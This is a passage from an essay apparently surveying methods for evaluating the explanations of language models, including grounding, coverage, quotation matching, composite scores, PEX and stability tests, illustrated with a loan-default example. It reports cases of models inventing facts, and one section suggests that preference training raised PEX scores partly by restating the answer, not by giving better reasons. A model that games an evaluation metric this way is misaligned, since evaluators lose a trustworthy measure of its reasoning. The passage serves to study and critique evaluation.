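This gives the scores already reported, 3/3 for A and C and 1/3 for B. The formula treats B's two errors alike, although the model apparently misread the debt ratio and made up the bankruptcy. *VeriGraph* (2026), a system for checking the answers of data-analysis agents, distinguishes such cases with two yes-or-no labels: whether the evidence supports the claim, and whether it is about the claim at all. The debt ratio would get "no" for the first and "yes" for the second, and the bankruptcy would get "no" for both.

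The score also depends on how finely the evaluator splits the rationale into claims. "Recent delinquencies" could count as two claims, that there were delinquencies and that they were recent. B would then score 2/4 instead of 1/3, although its text is the same. Scores are therefore comparable only if evaluators use the same splitting rules.

Choosing a label also takes judgement. Lenders often reserve "delinquency" for a payment at least 30 days late, and the file doesn't show how many days late this one was. *Single-Round Vector RAG* has a "partial" label for claims that go beyond the evidence in some detail, which might fit B's best claim. In that study, rerunning the language-model checker from scratch changed 10% to 14% of the verdicts, although the overall rates moved by at most four percentage points.

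Experts also disagree about whether evidence supports a claim. For *M2-Verify* (2026), Ansari, Zhang and colleagues asked pairs of experts whether figures and captions from scientific papers supported 200 claims, without showing them the intended labels. The experts agreed with each other on 79.6% of the general science claims and 65.4% of the medical ones. When experts saw the labels for a larger sample, they endorsed 84.9% of the medical labels. Ansari and colleagues attribute the higher figure to an easier task, but seeing the labels may also have swayed the experts. A checker that matches the labels 85% of the time may therefore be as accurate as these labels can measure.

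Even a perfect checker compares the rationale only with the input. If the applicant had inflated the 4,000 on the form, a rationale that repeated the figure would be grounded in the input but false.

### False claims and missing ones

Input grounding measures precision, the share of what the rationale states that is right. Like the average over claims in the previous section, it doesn't penalise omissions, so they need a separate measure:

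coverage = important facts that the rationale states correctly / important facts in the input

If the important facts are the debt burden, the late payments and the steady job, a rationale that mentions only the job scores 1/1 for grounding and 1/3 for coverage. Adding an invented bankruptcy to rationale A would leave its coverage at 3/3 but lower its grounding to 3/4. Averaging the two scores would give similar-looking numbers for a misleading omission and an invented fact.

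When a conventional program made the prediction, the evaluator can decide which facts are important by using the features that contributed most to it. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, did this for an applicant who earned $92,000 and wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture. Their program predicted a 94% chance of default, and a language model with 2.7 billion parameters wrote the explanation from a list of the main features behind that prediction.

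The explanation omitted the size of the loan, which had by far the largest effect. It listed the applicant's age, income and venture as raising the risk, although all three lowered it according to the program's attributions. Those three facts were in the applicant's profile, so checking the facts alone would have missed the reversed directions. Pratama and Tseng propose three automatic checks that would have caught these errors: every feature named must be among the drivers supplied, its direction must match, and the top driver must appear. They audited only one case, which is not enough to estimate a failure rate.

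False claims and omissions can also have different causes. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* compared explanations of unfavourable decisions across social groups, using five language models and data on credit, education and employment. Some groups received more false statements because certain feature values that were more common in those groups led the models to write plausible but wrong remarks. The number of features the explanations covered differed between groups mainly when the prompt disclosed a protected attribute such as sex or age. Using a more accurate model removed the differences in false statements, and withholding the protected attributes mostly removed the differences in coverage, but neither remedy fixed both.

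Some evaluators combine accuracy and relevance in a single score. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026), Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues had a language model score explanations of computer attacks from 1 to 5. The score went up for describing the attack correctly and down for contradictions or irrelevant details. A 3 could therefore mean that the explanation missed half the attack, or that it described the attack fully but added some unrelated file names. Two of the researchers rated 30 explanations on this scale, and their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.41.

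### Matching quotations

The cheapest automatic check is to make the model quote the input and search for the quotation. Exact matching fails on a stray line break, so most systems allow near matches. Li and colleagues first convert both texts to lower case and standardise spaces and special characters. Their program then slides the quotation q along the record and compares it with each stretch w of the same length:

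match = 100 × the highest value of LCS(q, w) / |q|

|q| is the number of characters in the quotation, and LCS is the length of the longest sequence of characters that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. A quotation passes if it scores 90 or above.

Paraphrases fail this test even when they are true. "Missed two payments last year" would not match "two late payments in the past 12 months". More seriously, a false figure can pass. Suppose the loan file contains the sentence "Debt payments take 45% of monthly income" and the rationale quotes it with 28% instead. Only two of the sentence's 40 characters differ, so the quotation scores 95. *VERDI* (2026), which checks quotations in the reasoning of LLM judges, requires 80% of the words to match. The false quotation would also pass that check, since six of its seven words are right. Numbers therefore need a separate, exact comparison.

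Shortened quotations carry a similar risk. When a quotation contains an ellipsis, the program in *EviGen* checks each piece separately and keeps the lowest score. "The applicant has ... defaulted" would score 100 against a file that reads "The applicant has never defaulted".

A genuine quotation can still be irrelevant to the point it is supposed to support, so Li and colleagues added a second stage. Each rationale lists five factors, each with a quotation and brief reasoning. GPT-4o judges whether the reasoning follows from the quotation and adds no facts of its own, and it also checks the overall summary. A rationale passes a stage only if every check in that stage succeeds.

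When Qwen3-32B read full records to predict attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), only 3.3% of its rationales passed the quotation stage, but all of those passed the reasoning stage. The 3.3% pass rate makes individual quotations look less accurate than they were, because one bad quotation fails the whole rationale. If the five factors in each rationale passed independently, about half of all factors passed (0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03).

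Llama-3.1-8B had the opposite problem. It could copy a sentence accurately and then draw the wrong conclusion from it. The model received passages that a separately trained predictor had picked out as informative. 70.1% of its ADHD rationales passed the quotation stage, but only 38.0% of those passed the reasoning stage.

### Entailment models and arithmetic

An entailment model takes two texts and predicts whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. It can accept a paraphrase such as "missed two payments last year", which string matching can't. It may misjudge a claim that follows only after a calculation. If the file gives 1,800 and 4,000 but not 45%, the model has to divide 1,800 by 4,000 to classify rationale A as right and B as wrong.

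A short program can do that division perfectly, but deciding which numbers to divide is harder. Suppose the 4,000 is take-home pay and the applicant earns 5,000 before tax. Debts then take 45% of take-home pay and 36% of pre-tax income, and a program that uses the wrong income will reject a true statement.

Vague wording causes a different problem because it can escape checking. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) uses the same kind of comparison with the SHAP table as Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, and names each feature that has an error so that the writing model can correct it. The extracting model may leave the value blank if the text gives none, so "a comfortable income" would escape the value check, however low the income was.

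### Asking a language model to check

Language models are popular as checkers because they can handle paraphrase, arithmetic and context in one prompt. In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty (2025) tested how well these models notice wrong numbers. They took true claims from fact-checking sites, changed the figures to make the claims false, and gave the models the altered claims with the original evidence. In one claim about revenue, for example, they changed 5,000,000 dollars to "fifty million dollars".

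When the wrong number was written in words like this, the models caught between 56% (DeepSeek-R1-32B) and 86% (GPT-5) of the false claims. But GPT-5 accepted only 76% of the unaltered, true claims. When Aarnes and Setty hid the number behind "#" symbols, no model rejected more than 26% of the claims. That result is weaker evidence of how well the models check claims, because a claim with a hidden number is arguably unverifiable rather than false.

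When the prompt included examples of altered claims, Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode caught 90% of the wrong numbers written in words, up from 78%, but it accepted only 71% of the unaltered true claims, down from 86%. An evaluator who reports only the errors caught would miss that drop. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and the evidence was longer and messier than a loan file, so current models should do better on a simple case.

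### Is checking easier than writing?

Models that make numerical mistakes when they write explanations may also be unreliable at finding such mistakes. In *TSQueryBench*, Sivalingam, Mandal and colleagues (2026) used the same data to test how well models write explanations and how well they find numerical mistakes in them. They generated 500 artificial time series of 100 to 500 points, 50 for each of ten kinds of question, such as whether there is a sudden spike or whether the average shifts halfway through.

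A program wrote three explanations for each series. The correct one contained the true statistics. The partly correct one identified the right pattern but had each number altered by up to 15%. The incorrect one denied the pattern, put it in the wrong place or misdescribed it. Six models then did four tasks:

- They wrote their own explanation, which one human annotator graded against the data.
- They picked the best of the three prepared explanations.
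- They labelled single explanations as correct, partly correct or incorrect.
- They listed every anomaly in a separate set of 100 series.

The table gives the share of correct results on the first three tasks. Guessing would get a third of the picks right, so I added a column that adjusts for this using (accuracy − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3).

| Model | Writes correctly | Picks correctly | Picks, adjusted for guessing | Labels correctly |
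|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.38 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.35 |

Sivalingam and colleagues conclude that models which fail to write correct explanations still reliably recognise them. This fairly describes Qwen 3 8B, but not LLaMA 3.1 8B or Claude 3 Haiku, which labelled single explanations about as well as guessing would. After the adjustment, Haiku was also worse at picking explanations than at writing them.

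The detailed results contain exceptions to the researchers' claim that models were better at picking the correct explanation than at writing one on every kind of question. For sudden spikes, Gemma 4 31B wrote a correct explanation 98% of the time but picked the correct one only 50% of the time. For DeepSeek v3.2, the figures were 94% and 54%. The claim holds better for changes in volatility, where no model wrote a correct explanation more than 4% of the time, and models picked the correct one 36% to 62% of the time.

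Checking an explanation might be easier than writing one because the checker knows from a prepared explanation where to look and which figure to test. In one example, Qwen's own explanation failed because it placed a change in volatility at step 34 instead of step 45 and gave no standard deviations. For the same series, Qwen then picked the right explanation, which stated the correct step and both standard deviations.

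A model could also have done fairly well on style alone, because the program wrote the incorrect explanations in wordy, hedged language and the correct ones from crisp templates. Some of the partly correct explanations must have been almost right, since an alteration of up to 15% can be as small as 1%.

Finding anomalies without a prepared explanation was harder. Gemma 4 31B did best, but it got the number of anomalies right in only 45% of series. It still located most of them, with an F1 score (which combines precision and coverage) of 0.88. The models generally reported too many anomalies.

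### What a total score hides

Several frameworks add a truth check to other measures and report the total. An early one is *Explingo* (2024), by Zytek, Pido and colleagues, in which GPT-4o turns SHAP values into short narratives and a second prompt to GPT-4o grades them. Accuracy (A) is 1 if everything in the narrative matches the SHAP explanation and 0 otherwise. Completeness (C) is 2 if the narrative gives every feature with its value and direction, 1 if it names every feature but lacks some of those details, and 0 if it leaves a feature out. Fluency (F) and conciseness (S) each run from 0 to 4. With the weights that Zytek and colleagues chose, the total is:

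G = 4A + 2C + F + S

This keeps false claims and omissions separate until the last step. The grader matched human labels on 96% of 50 test narratives for accuracy and on 96% of another 50 for completeness. But the researchers had adjusted the prompts on those same narratives until agreement reached at least 95%, so the figures probably overstate how well the grader would match human labels on new narratives.

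The total has a maximum of 16. A false narrative that is complete, fluent and short can score 12, while a true and complete one that is long-winded and in the wrong style can score 8. One set of narratives about suspicious PDF files scored 0 for accuracy and still averaged 10.8 in total. Zytek and colleagues suspect the grader was partly at fault, because these narratives used phrases such as "the larger file size" and the grader had no information about typical sizes. Whatever the cause, a reader who saw only the total would miss a problem that needed investigating.

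The total score also rose after a change that made the narratives less accurate. With the basic prompt and no example narratives, every narrative counted as accurate and the average total was 11.3. With five handwritten examples, the accurate share fell to 78%, but the average total rose to 13.7 because the narratives were shorter and closer to the desired style.

*LExT* (2025), by Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues, combines more components. It first computes plausibility (P) as the average of two parts:

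- Correctness rests mainly on the cosine similarity between the explanation and an expert's explanation, multiplied by (shared medical terms / medical terms in the model's explanation)^0.2. A fallback has another model guess the question from the explanation and compares the guess with the real question.
- Consistency is 1 minus the variance of the similarity scores over five repeated runs and over three rewordings of the prompt.

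Faithfulness (F) has three parts:

- The question-answer score is the share of questions, generated from the explanation, that the model says the explanation can answer.
- Counterfactual stability is highest when the model changes its answer after reading an explanation rewritten to support the opposite answer.
- Contextual faithfulness is the share of "unknown" replies when the researchers remove important words one at a time. It is 0 if the model still answers after they remove all of them together.

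The final score is the harmonic mean, which stays low if either P or F is low:

LExT = 2PF / (P + F)

Shailya and colleagues applied this to six models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of medical questions. Llama 3 scored highest on pain treatment (0.66) and Gemma scored highest on biomedical research questions (0.69), ahead of three models trained specifically for medicine.

The consistency score barely distinguishes the models, since every score was between 0.96 and 1.00. It is calculated from the variance of the similarities, which is small when they lie between 0 and 1. In one of the researchers' examples, similarity fell from 0.87 on the first run to 0.32 on the fifth, whose output was gibberish. If the other three runs had matched the first, consistency would still have been 0.95. These high consistency scores raise every model's plausibility score. For example, the medical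 model Meditron scored 0.33 for correctness on the pain questions but 0.66 for plausibility.

The harmonic mean doesn't protect against a failure inside one of its two components, either. On the pain questions, Gemma scored 0 for contextual faithfulness, but its 0.47 for counterfactual stability raised its overall faithfulness score to 0.23. Shailya and colleagues describe faithfulness as the average of all its parts, but in 11 of 12 cases the reported value equals the average of just these two scores, so the question-answer score seems to have been left out.

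None of the components compares the rationale's claims with the details of the case one by one. The question-answer score looks closest to doing this, but its questions come from the rationale. Rationale B could earn full credit for containing the answer "28%" to "What is the debt-to-income ratio?", whether or not that figure is correct.

A total score can be badly misleading. In the loan example, it ranks B, the rationale with the invented bankruptcy, above A. The terminology rule from the previous section gave B 1.0 and A 0.2, while input grounding gives B 0.33 and A 1.0. B leads by 0.67 to 0.60 on the ordinary average, and by a wider margin, 0.50 to 0.33, on the harmonic mean.

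A minimum score for each component avoids this. Zytek and colleagues suggest hiding narratives that score below some threshold. If the threshold were a total of 10, the average PDF narrative with an accuracy of 0 would pass. Separately requiring an accuracy of 1 would hide it, but would also hide some true narratives that the grader had misjudged.

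## Do the number and the reasons stay consistent?

Rationale C passed every check on its facts, but it calls an 18% chance of default negligible, a fault that readers can find only by comparing the reasons with the number. Researchers call this fault "inconsistency", but they also use the word for several other faults, and a model can pass one consistency test while failing the others.

| Test | What the evaluator compares | A failure in the loan example |
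|---|---|---|
| Internal contradiction | Statements within one rationale | "Income is steady", then "the unstable income is a concern" |
| Number-rationale agreement | The reasons and the number beside them | Rationale C, with 18% and "negligible" |
| Stability | Answers to the same case, rerun or reworded | 18% on one run and 31% on the next |
| Coherence across related cases | Answers to cases that differ in a known way | The debt ratio rises and the estimate falls |

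Wang and colleagues also use the name "rationale consistency", but for a measure of how many human reasons a model recovers. It doesn't test whether the model's own outputs are consistent with each other.

### Contradictions within a rationale

For *Self-Filtered Distillation with LLMs-generated Trust Indicators for Reliable Patent Classification* (2025), three annotators scored the logical consistency of rationales from 1 to 5. Under their guidelines, a rationale scores 1 if it describes an invention as "implemented in hardware circuits" and later as purely software, and 3 if it begins with classification algorithms and drifts to data preparation. Drifting between topics is not a contradiction, so an average on this scale mixes two different faults.

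An evaluator who wants to count only contradictions can run an entailment model on every pair of claims. A rationale with three claims has 3 pairs to check, while one with twenty has 190. Reasons that support opposite conclusions don't necessarily contradict each other. For example, a rationale can say both that late payments raise the applicant's risk and that the steady job lowers it.

### Reasons that do not fit the number

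It is fairly easy to check whether an answer agrees with its rationale when the answer is yes or no. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), models judged whether code met its requirements and explained their verdicts. GPT-4o then labelled each verdict and rationale as consistent, contradictory or unclear, under instructions to ignore whether the code was correct. Because this check measures only agreement, a rationale with false reasons, like B, can still pass.

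A percentage is harder to check because no single word corresponds to 18%. An evaluator can hide the number, show the rationale to several readers and ask them to estimate the risk. If they guess 20% from rationale A and 2% from rationale C, the gaps from 18% are 2 and 16 percentage points. The readers need to know how often borrowers default in general, because a "high" risk might mean 15% to a lender and 60% to someone else.

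*A Finetuned SpeechLLM for Joint Multi-Granular L2 Assessment and Natural-Language Rationales* (Parikh, Tejedor-Garcia and colleagues, 2026) makes a coarser comparison. The researchers trained a model to grade recordings of Mandarin speakers reading English sentences on five levels, from "worst" to "excellent", and then write a rationale. A second language model classified the tone of 1,941 rationales as positive, neutral or negative. The tone matched the first model's own accuracy grade in 88% to 91% of cases, depending on the grade, and almost all mismatches were one step apart.

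However, when human raters had given a negative grade, only 44.5% of the rationales were negative, while 47.4% were neutral and 8.0% were positive. The model graded weak speakers too high, and its rationales were too favorable in the same way. The high agreement between the model's grades and rationales is also unsurprising, because the model generated the grades first and they were in its context when it generated the rationale.

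### Measuring support with PEX

A reason that supports two opposite answers equally well does not explain either of them. In an example from *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness* (Zhao and Daumé, 2025), GPT-4 cited a hotel review's positive language as a sign that the review was truthful, then cited the same language when it had to explain why the review was deceptive.

Their measure, prediction-explanation consistency (PEX), compares how likely the model is to write explanation e for its answer a and for the opposite answer, given question q:

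C(e) = log [ M(e | q, a) / M(e | q, not a) ]

M is the probability that the model assigns. The probability of a whole text is hard to estimate well and depends on the text's length, so Zhao and Daumé used Bayes' rule to get a version that needs only the probabilities of the answers:

C′(e) = log [ M(a | q, e) / M(not a | q, e) ] − log [ M(a | q) / M(not a | q) ]

PEX is the amount by which a rationale changes the log odds a model assigns to the answer. Suppose a model gives "will repay" a probability of 82%. The odds are 4.6 to 1, and the log odds, their natural logarithm, are 1.5. If a rationale raises the probability to 90%, the log odds become 2.2 and PEX is +0.7, while a drop to 70% gives a PEX of −0.7.

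PEX would not catch the fault in rationale C. Calling the risk negligible might push the probability of repayment to 99%, for a score of +3.1. A higher score means stronger support for the label, so exaggeration improves a rationale's result. The measure suits the yes-or-no tasks that Zhao and Daumé designed it for, but checking a percentage also requires something like the guessing test.

Zhao and Daumé tested three open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on hotel and product reviews, half of them fake. They first fine-tuned the models to detect fake reviews, since the original models did little better than chance. Taken literally, a score below zero means that an explanation made the model less confident in the answer it was supposed to justify. Mistral's explanations scored below zero 86% of the time, Llama-2's 75% and Yi-1.5's 62%.

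To train the models to score better on PEX, they sampled 80 explanations for each review and prediction and ranked them by PEX. They paired explanations from the top 10% of the ranking with explanations from the bottom 10% for hotels, and used 5% for products. They then trained the models on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to write the preferred text in each pair. The table shows the models' average scores after the fake-review training alone and after the added preference training.

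| Reviews | Model | Before | After | Gain in points | Gain as a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | Mistral | −5.6 | −0.5 | 5.1 | 91% |
| Hotels | Llama-2 | −3.9 | 2.7 | 6.6 | 169% |
| Hotels | Yi-1.5 | 1.3 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 292% |
| Products | Mistral | −6.5 | −3.7 | 2.8 | 43% |
| Products | Llama-2 | −4.4 | −1.8 | 2.6 | 59% |
| Products | Yi-1.5 | −1.7 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 106% |

Zhao and Daumé report improvements of 43.1% to 292.3%, calculated by dividing each gain in points by the size of the starting score. These percentages mean very little on a scale that includes both negative and positive scores. The 292.3% comes from the model that started closest to zero, and the largest gain in points is only a 169% improvement. After training, three of the six averages were still negative, and only two passed 2, the level Zhao and Daumé take to show consistency.

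Some of the gain may also have come from restating the answer. In one of Zhao and Daumé's examples, the explanation before preference training begins with its reasons and scores −2.7. The one after training begins with a statement that the review is truthful, and scores 2.0. A model that reads this statement will naturally assign "truthful" a higher probability, whatever reasons follow. One example cannot show how common this was, but an evaluator could remove such statements before scoring, as Pal and colleagues did when they passed reasoning between models. Zhao and Daumé also have separate evidence of improvement, since the new explanations helped other models learn to imitate the predictions.

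The PEX score also depends on the wording of the prompt. Zhao and Daumé computed it with three prompt formats, and the Kendall correlations between the resulting rankings were roughly 0.3 to 0.6. They call this relatively robust, but a correlation of 0.4 means that two formats rank 30% of pairs of explanations in opposite orders, so small differences in PEX between individual explanations should be given little weight.

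### Running the same case again

Stability needs one measure for the numbers and another for the reasons. A common choice for the numbers is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which compares the differences between cases with the variation between runs. Several versions exist. One of them, called ICC(3,1), is:

ICC = (B − W) / (B + (k − 1) × W)

Here k is the number of runs, and B is k times the variance of the cases' average scores. W is the variance left after subtracting each case's average and any shift that affects a whole run. An ICC of 1 means the runs differ only by such a shift, and a value near 0 means a case's score depends mostly on the run.

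Suppose a model estimates the risk of default for three applicants, twice each:

| Group | First run | Second run | B | W | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very different applicants | 8, 18, 40 | 10, 16, 40 | 518 | 2 | 0.99 |
| Similar applicants | 16, 18, 20 | 18, 16, 20 | 6 | 2 | 0.50 |

In both groups one estimate rises by 2 points, one falls by 2 and one stays the same. The estimates change equally between runs, but the ICC is 0.99 for one group and 0.50 for the other because it depends on how much the applicants differ. A high ICC on a mixed group therefore doesn't guarantee that the model can rank applicants who are nearly alike. This version of the ICC also ignores uniform shifts. If every estimate were 10 points higher in the second run, the ICC would be 1, although many loan decisions might change. An evaluation should report the typical difference between runs, in percentage points,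 alongside the ICC.

For reasons, an evaluator can list the factors that each rationale mentions and compute the Jaccard similarity, the number of factors in both lists divided by the number in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If one run cites {debt ratio, late payments} and the next cites {debt ratio, income}, they share one of three distinct factors, so their Jaccard similarity J is 1/3, even though half of each list matches. For two lists of equal length that share a proportion s of their entries, J = s / (2 − s), so sharing half gives 0.33 and sharing four-fifths gives 0.67.

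Jaccard similarity ignores order. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) uses a stricter measure, positional instability, for models that rank their three main reasons. It is the share of the three positions whose text changes when the researchers give the model the same input again. If "debt ratio, late payments, steady job" becomes "late payments, debt ratio, steady job", the Jaccard similarity is still 1, but two of the three positions have changed.

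Jaccard similarity also does not capture whether a factor raises or lowers the risk. If the steady job lowers the risk in one run's rationale and raises it in another's, both lists still contain "steady job". The evaluator can fix this by recording "steady job, lowers risk" and "steady job, raises risk" as different entries.

Measuring similarity between whole texts is a worse way to detect a reversal. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) tested nine embedding models on a headline saying that polar bear DNA may help fight obesity. Each model compared the headline with a paraphrase and with its negation. The paraphrase scored 0.82 to 0.95 and the negation 0.93 to 0.97. Eight of the nine models rated the negation as closer to the original, and the ninth gave a tie.

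Among sentence pairs that people had rated as nearly equivalent, the embedding models placed a sentence closer to its own negation than to its near-equivalent about 23% of the time. Cao attributes this to the embeddings giving topic and sentence structure more weight than negation. "The high debt ratio raises the risk" and "The high debt ratio does not raise the risk" have the same topic and nearly the same words, so a stability score based on embeddings could be high even for a model whose reasons repeatedly contradict each other.

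Rewording the question tests whether the model responds to the case or to the phrasing. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) defines a mismatch rate, the share of questions where the answer to the original wording differs from the majority answer across paraphrases. It also defines a non-determinism rate, the share of questions whose paraphrases produce at least two distinct answers. Neither rate works well for percentages, because 18% and 19% count as distinct answers and there may be no majority. An evaluator can instead treat each wording as a run and compute the ICC.

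### Similar scores with different keywords

*Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?* (Loweimi, de la Fuente Garcia and colleagues, 2026) measured how stable both the numbers and the reasons were. It used recordings of 111 people in Scotland, with a median age of 62, who talked for a minute or two about daily life during the Covid-19 lockdown. On the same day, each speaker filled in the Hospital Anxiety and Depression Scale, a questionnaire that gives separate scores from 0 to 21 for anxiety and depression.

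Three open models, Phi-4, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, read each transcript, estimated both scores and listed keywords from the transcript that had influenced each estimate. Each model did this three times at ordinary sampling settings. The researchers repeated the procedure with transcripts from three versions of the speech recognition program Whisper, which got 8.6% to 10.1% of the words wrong.

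In the table, the keyword results come from the human transcripts only, while the score reliability covers the Whisper transcripts too.

| | Phi-4 | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reliability (ICC), all transcripts | 0.89 to 0.93 | 0.95 to 0.96 | 0.75 and 0.82 with human transcripts, 0.36 and 0.38 with the smallest Whisper |
| Anxiety keywords found in the transcript | 93.0% | 94.3% | 77.4% |
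| Depression keywords found in the transcript | 94.3% | 94.6% | 80.8% |
| Overlap of depression keywords between runs (Jaccard) | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.21 |

An ICC above 0.9 is conventionally considered excellent and one below 0.5 poor. Transcription errors barely affected Phi-4 and Gemma, but Llama's ICC fell from good to poor. A separate test for shifts between whole runs, which the ICC would miss, found none for Phi-4 or Gemma. It found shifts for Llama with the smallest Whisper, but the p-values were 0.03 and 0.04, and with 24 such tests, one or two would fall below 0.05 by chance.

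Reliable scores were not necessarily accurate. Gemma had the highest ICC throughout, yet its scores had a rank correlation of only 0.38 to 0.48 with the questionnaire. Phi-4's scores were a little less repeatable but correlated slightly better with the questionnaire, at 0.43 to 0.56.

The keyword results also need careful interpretation. Loweimi and colleagues counted a keyword as grounded if it appeared in the transcript, exactly or with small spelling differences. They describe the ungrounded keywords from Phi-4 and Gemma as fabricated, but Llama's were often clinical labels such as "lack of motivation" and "social withdrawal". String matching cannot show whether these labels fairly summarize what a speaker said or were copied from the prompt, which gives "lack of motivation" as an example of a sign of depression.

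Loweimi and colleagues compared models in pairs and concluded that they agree far more on what to predict than on why. The rank correlation between two models' scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.87, and was highest for Phi-4 and Gemma. The overlap between two models' keywords was only 0.22 to 0.25 for anxiety and 0.07 to 0.17 for depression.

### Different reasons or different words?

Models can share few keywords even when they have the same reasons, so the overlap scores can't establish whether their reasons differed. Suppose one model cites {"can't sleep", "erm", "on my own"} and another cites {"awake all night", "erm", "miss my family"}. They share one keyword out of five, so the Jaccard similarity is 0.2. Grouping the keywords by reason would turn both sets into {poor sleep, hesitation, loneliness} and raise the similarity to 1. Llama tends to write labels instead of quotations, which would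 lower its overlap with the other models even if all three had identified the same evidence.

The score correlation and the keyword overlap are also on different scales, so the gap of 0.5 to 0.7 that Loweimi and colleagues describe between them has no clear meaning. The correlation measures how similarly two models rank 111 speakers, and it can be perfect even if one model always scores 5 points higher. The keyword overlap is a Jaccard similarity, which measures exact matches for one speaker at a time. For lists of equal length, a Jaccard similarity of 0.25 means that 40% of the entries are the same.

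The keyword overlap between models is better judged against the overlap between runs of the same model. Llama's depression keywords had a similarity of 0.21 with its own keywords from another run, and an average of 0.12 with those of the other models. Phi-4's keywords had a similarity of only 0.38 between runs, although its depression scores hardly changed. Much of the disagreement between models therefore looks like the ordinary variation that occurs when a model picks a few phrases from a transcript that contains many suitable ones. Gemma is the exception, because it mostly repeated its own keywords (0.62) but shared few of them with the other models (0.10).

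To tell different reasons from different wording, people who do not know which model wrote each keyword could group the keywords by meaning before the overlap is computed. If the overlap between models stayed low, the models would be giving different reasons, but if it rose to the level found between runs of the same model, the difference would be mostly wording.

Loweimi and colleagues recommend treating only keywords that recur across models or runs as robust evidence. This would remove many accidental choices, but recurring keywords can also mislead. The filler word "erm" was prominent in all three models' anxiety keywords, so it would easily pass this test whether or not it indicates anxiety, and the prompt had named it as a hesitation marker to look for. Loweimi and colleagues suspect that Phi-4 gave "erm" too much weight, because Whisper tends to delete such fillers and Phi-4's correlation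 with the anxiety questionnaire rose from 0.47 to 0.50 with the smallest Whisper model. The evidence for this is thin, since the correlation fell to 0.43 with the largest Whisper model.

### What should happen when only the debt ratio rises

An evaluator can test a prediction without knowing the right answer by comparing the model's estimates for related cases. Suppose the loan applicant's monthly debt payments rise from 1,800 to 2,200, raising the debt ratio from 45% to 55%, while everything else in the file stays the same. Nobody knows the applicant's true chance of default, but the model's estimate of it should not go down.

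Because estimates vary between runs, the test needs some tolerance. Ludwick and Hsiao (2026), in *SANE*, a system that generates tests for LLM judges, write the condition as:

new score ≥ old score − ε

The tolerance ε allows for random variation. If reruns of the unchanged file typically differ by up to 3 points, a new estimate of 24% passes and 12% fails. An estimate of 16% is lower than 18% but within the tolerance, so the evaluator should average more runs before drawing a conclusion.

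Ludwick and Hsiao accept a test case only if the expected direction suits what the score is meant to measure, the altered text contains the intended change, and the expectation applies to that case. In the loan file, the evaluator would have to update every mention of the debt ratio. Otherwise the model might be reacting to a file that contradicts itself.

Some features don't move predictions in a consistent direction. In the credit program that Pratama and Tseng audited, income moved the predicted risk in its more common direction for only 53% of applicants. They note that part of this inconsistency may be legitimate, because the effect of income can depend on the size of the loan. The debt ratio is a safer choice for a test because lenders broadly agree on which way it affects risk.

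*Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk* (2026) examines a conventional program, not a language model, that predicted whether bladder cancer would return. The researchers worsened one feature of a patient's disease by one level, kept the rest fixed and recorded whether the predicted risk fell. Adding or worsening carcinoma in situ, an early form of cancer, lowered the predicted risk in 90.2% of cases, once by 20 percentage points. Across seven features, 47.5% of the changes moved the prediction the wrong way, about the rate expected of a program that had learned nothing about direction.

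Qu and Färber (2026), in *Vital Trace*, ran a similar test on a group of language-model agents that predict whether intensive-care patients will deteriorate. They altered measurements to simulate improvement or decline, and the predicted risk moved in the expected direction in at least 79.2% of cases. They call this stable and clinically coherent, but the prediction could still have failed to move as expected in up to about one in five cases, even though the changes were chosen to have an obvious direction.

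Probabilities also have to obey arithmetic. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested ten such rules. For example, the chance of default within one year cannot exceed the chance of default within two, and the chances of default and no default must add up to 100%. They measure a violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the model's probabilities. For a probability p of an event and a probability q of its opposite, this is:

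V = −2 log [ √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) ]

A model that assigns a probability of 18% to default and 82% to no default has V = 0. If it instead assigns 75% to no default, V is 0.007, which is below the threshold of 0.01 that Paleka and colleagues set to allow for noise. If it assigns 90%, V is 0.014 and the model fails the check.

Forecasters that violated these rules less often also tended to make more accurate forecasts. The correlation was above 0.9 for some rules but weak for others. But when Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy certain rules, the forecasts didn't become more accurate or satisfy the other rules any better.

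### Reasons that apply to more than one case

A rationale often contains a general claim that implies answers to other questions. *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that answers that sparrows can fly because all birds can, then answers that penguins can't. A lending model would be inconsistent in the same way if it told one applicant that any debt ratio above 40% means high risk, then ignored a ratio of 50% in the next file.

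Chen and colleagues tried to correct this fault by fine-tuning LLaMA-2-13B on examples generated by two other models. GPT-4 read a question with its explanation and wrote follow-up questions whose answers should follow from the explanation. Claude 2 then answered them consistently with the explanation. The researchers defined consistency as the share of follow-up answers that matched what a reader would expect from the original explanation, using a language model as the reader.

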